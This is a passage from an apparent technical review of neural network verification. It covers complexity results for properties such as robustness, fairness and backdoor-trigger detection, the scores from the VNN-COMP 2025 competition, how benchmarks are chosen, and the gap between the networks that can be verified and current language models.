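Each cut-off takes two ReLUs. If the formula has m clauses and some assignment satisfies them all, the output reaches m. Otherwise it never exceeds m − 1, because no input gives a higher output than the assignment it rounds to. In the example, a = true and b = c = false corresponds to (1, 0, 0) and gives 2, while (0.75, 0, 0), which rounds to the same assignment, gives 1.5. The property "the output is always below m − ½" is therefore true exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 1,201 neurons, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU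 network would solve 3-SAT quickly.

This is a worst-case result. A trained network may be far easier to check than one that encodes a difficult formula, and complexity theory doesn't predict how long a particular query will take.

### What changes the answer

Proving that a property holds means showing that no violation exists. This problem is in co-NP because a computer can quickly check a proposed violation. In 2024 Wurm showed that classification robustness, standard robustness, Lipschitz robustness, global standard robustness and equivalence are all co-NP-complete for ReLU networks under the L-infinity norm. Global standard robustness is therefore in the same complexity class as the local version. It can still take much longer to check in practice, because joining two copies of a network squares the number of sign combinations.

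The norm matters because linear inequalities can describe L1 and L-infinity balls, which have flat sides, but not L2 balls, which are round. The 2024 proof of membership in co-NP therefore doesn't cover L2. L2 robustness isn't necessarily harder, and it looks possible to extend the proof to L2 for classification robustness. Once the signs are fixed, finding the nearest misclassified input is a convex quadratic program, which can also be solved in polynomial time.

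The activation function has a larger effect. If every neuron outputs its weighted sum, the network is linear and all these properties can be checked in polynomial time. With the usual S-shaped functions, searching for a violation is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class of such problems, ∃ℝ, contains NP and is probably larger. Wurm warns that the search might be undecidable with functions similar to the exponential. The type of arithmetic also affects the difficulty. Wurm cites work by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer showing that verification with finite-precision numbers is PSPACE-complete for specifications about individual bits.

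### Properties with more than one kind of quantifier

The 2026 paper classifies properties by their quantifiers and by whether they vary the inputs or the weights. Its results involve four more complexity classes. Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there a p such that, for all x, ...?", and Π₂ᴾ contains those of the form "for every x, is there a p such that ...?". ∀ℝ is like ∃ℝ but with "for all" in place of "there is", and ∃∀ℝ uses "there is" followed by "for all". "At most" means that only an upper limit on the complexity is known.

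| Question | Quantifiers | Class for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Can an allowed input give an output in a certain set? | ∃x | NP-complete |
| Do all allowed inputs give acceptable outputs? Are two networks equivalent? | ∀x | co-NP-complete |
| Is the output independent of secret inputs? | ∀x, x′ | co-NP-complete |
| Is the network monotone? Is it counterfactually fair? | ∀x, x′ | co-NP-complete |
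| Are all inputs that lead to a given output region close together? | ∀x, x′ | co-NP-complete |
| Is there no smaller equivalent network? | ∀ network ∃x | At most Π₂ᴾ |
| Is there a backdoor trigger with values from a finite list? | ∃ trigger ∀x | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Is there a backdoor trigger with any real values? | ∃ trigger ∀x | At most Σ₂ᴾ |
| Can a small change fool the network at every input? | ∀x ∃ change | At most Π₂ᴾ |
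| Do two groups of inputs give nearly the same set of outputs? | ∀x ∃x′ | At most Π₂ᴾ |
| Can a network of limited size keep the behaviour but lose the watermark? | ∃ network ∀x | At most Σ₂ᴾ, if weights have limited length |
| Can changing a few weights repair the network? | ∃ weights ∀x | At most Σ₂ᴾ for weights on a finite grid, ∃∀ℝ for real weights |
| Can small errors in the weights cause a bad output? | ∃ weights ∃x | ∃ℝ-complete |
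| Is every output safe despite small errors in the weights? | ∀ weights ∀x | ∀ℝ-complete |

Checking monotonicity or counterfactual fairness (in the sense of swapping a recorded attribute) is as hard, up to a polynomial factor, as checking that outputs stay within limits. The proof for monotonicity reuses the 3-SAT network. Let g be a signal that is zero everywhere if the formula can't be satisfied and reaches 1 otherwise. Add an input t between 0 and 1 and output relu(g − t). If g is always zero, the output is constant and therefore monotone in t. If g is positive anywhere, raising t from 0 lowers the output there, so monotonicity fails.

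Detecting a backdoor means determining whether some patch forces the same class on every image that carries it. Calling a verifier on every possible patch is impractical, because even a patch of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ versions. Wurm proves that no method can replace this search with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier, unless several complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are equal.

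The result applies to triggers with finitely many possible pixel values. If the pixels can take any real value, the construction fails, because an input of ½ makes both "a" and "not a" false. Wurm suggests that this could explain why gradient-based detectors often reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. The evidence is thin, since the example is a one-variable formula and not a trained network.

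Uncertain weights make checking hard for a different reason. With fixed weights, every step before the ReLUs is linear in the input. If a weight is also unknown, the network multiplies two unknown quantities, and several layers can build up complicated polynomials. Searching for a bad output is then ∃ℝ-complete even for networks without ReLUs, which are otherwise easy to check. Reducing the tolerance on each weight doesn't help. However, the proof needs many uncertain weights, some used in two places, as in a convolutional layer. The complexity of checking a network with a single faulty weight is still open.

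Wurm also argues that complete independence from secret inputs is too strict for trained networks, and that people instead want to compare two groups, which is one complexity level higher. That seems too pessimistic, because a simpler requirement is that the output changes by at most δ whenever only the secret inputs change. This requirement uses only "for all" quantifiers, so by his own argument it stays in co-NP.

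The table leaves out properties about proportions, such as demographic parity, which require counting rather than a search for one bad input. The paper is a preprint dated 25 September 2026. Wurm says that the language model Claude helped propose definitions and draft arguments, and that he checked every proof.

### The 2025 competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP tests verification tools on benchmark problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams submitted tools and one withdrew. There were 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one, and scores were rescaled so that the best tool on each benchmark received 100. The time limits for all problems in a benchmark could total at most six hours.

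The organisers scored the results twice, because rounding made some counterexamples violate a property on one machine but not on another. The second time, they accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 0.000001. These are the results for the regular track, where the maximum score was 1,600:

| Tool | Score, exact check | Correct answers, exact check | Wrong answers, exact check | Wrong answers, with tolerance |
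|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 55 | 437 |

Answers counted as wrong include violations reported without a valid counterexample. SobolBox is a falsification tool that samples inputs, improves the most promising ones and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. With the tolerance, 437 of its 1,494 answers counted as wrong, which shows the risk of treating a failed search as a proof. The best tools now mostly use linear bounds and branch and bound, running on graphics processors (GPUs).

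The seventh competition was due to present its results in Lisbon on 24–25 July 2026, according to Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*.

### Whether tools decide what people study

Robustness is the largest group among the 25 benchmarks of 2025, but not a majority. Their descriptions suggest this division:

| Kind of property | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Robustness to changes in pixels or other inputs | 7 |
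| Robustness to camera movement, learned distortions or rewording | 3 |
| Robustness mixed with other properties | 2 |
| Other properties of an application, such as control or power grids | 7 |
| Artificial problems, mostly for testing verifiers | 3 |
| No description published | 3 |

Tool developers strongly influence this selection. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and the winning team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 25. The teams don't simply favour robustness, though, since the regular track includes cersyve and ACAS Xu while several robustness benchmarks are in the extended track.

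The tools' influence is clearer in how people write the problems. One database system uses a tree of small networks, but its benchmark replaces the tree with a single larger network because verifiers can't easily handle switching between networks. The power-grid benchmark puts sines and cosines inside the network because VNN-LIB, the specification format, doesn't support them. A drone-stability benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a ReLU network that approximates them. In each case, the proof is about a different system from the original, or at least a different representation of it.

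None of the described benchmarks covers fairness, backdoors or errors in the weights. The mathematics is enough to explain why backdoors and weight errors are missing, because today's verifiers search for one bad input to a network with fixed weights. Individual fairness is in the same complexity class as robustness, so complexity can't explain its absence. More likely reasons are the old format's limit of one network per query and the loose bounds on pairs of runs, and developers can change both.

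### How large the verified networks are

The largest network in the 2025 competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, about 1,300 times as many. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model from 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many.

These ratios understate the gap, because the largest verification problems are large mainly in parameter count. Some of the VGGNet-16 properties let only a single pixel change. The networks in another benchmark have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and most of their weights are zero. The CIFAR-100 networks, where all 3,072 inputs can vary slightly, have at most 3.8 million parameters. Current language models are transformers, but the two networks in the competition's vision transformer benchmark have at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers used fewer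 layers and replaced a standard component to make them easier to verify.

Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* reports a test on a network with about a billion weights in a single hidden layer. Computing linear bounds took about 27 GB on one GPU, and splitting the work between two GPUs halved the memory needed on each. For deeper networks, splitting the work this way made the bounds much looser. Splitting only the stored weights left the bounds unchanged and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39%. But during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes for individual neurons take up most of the memory, so splitting the weights doesn't remove the main bottleneck.

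Researchers can also verify a small network attached to a large one. In the safeNLP benchmark, the language model Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into a vector, and a classifier with about 4,000 parameters detects, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. The verifier checks the classifier on boxes around the vectors of reworded sentences. A proof covers the classifier within those boxes, but not Sentence-BERT, which could map another rewording to a point outside them.
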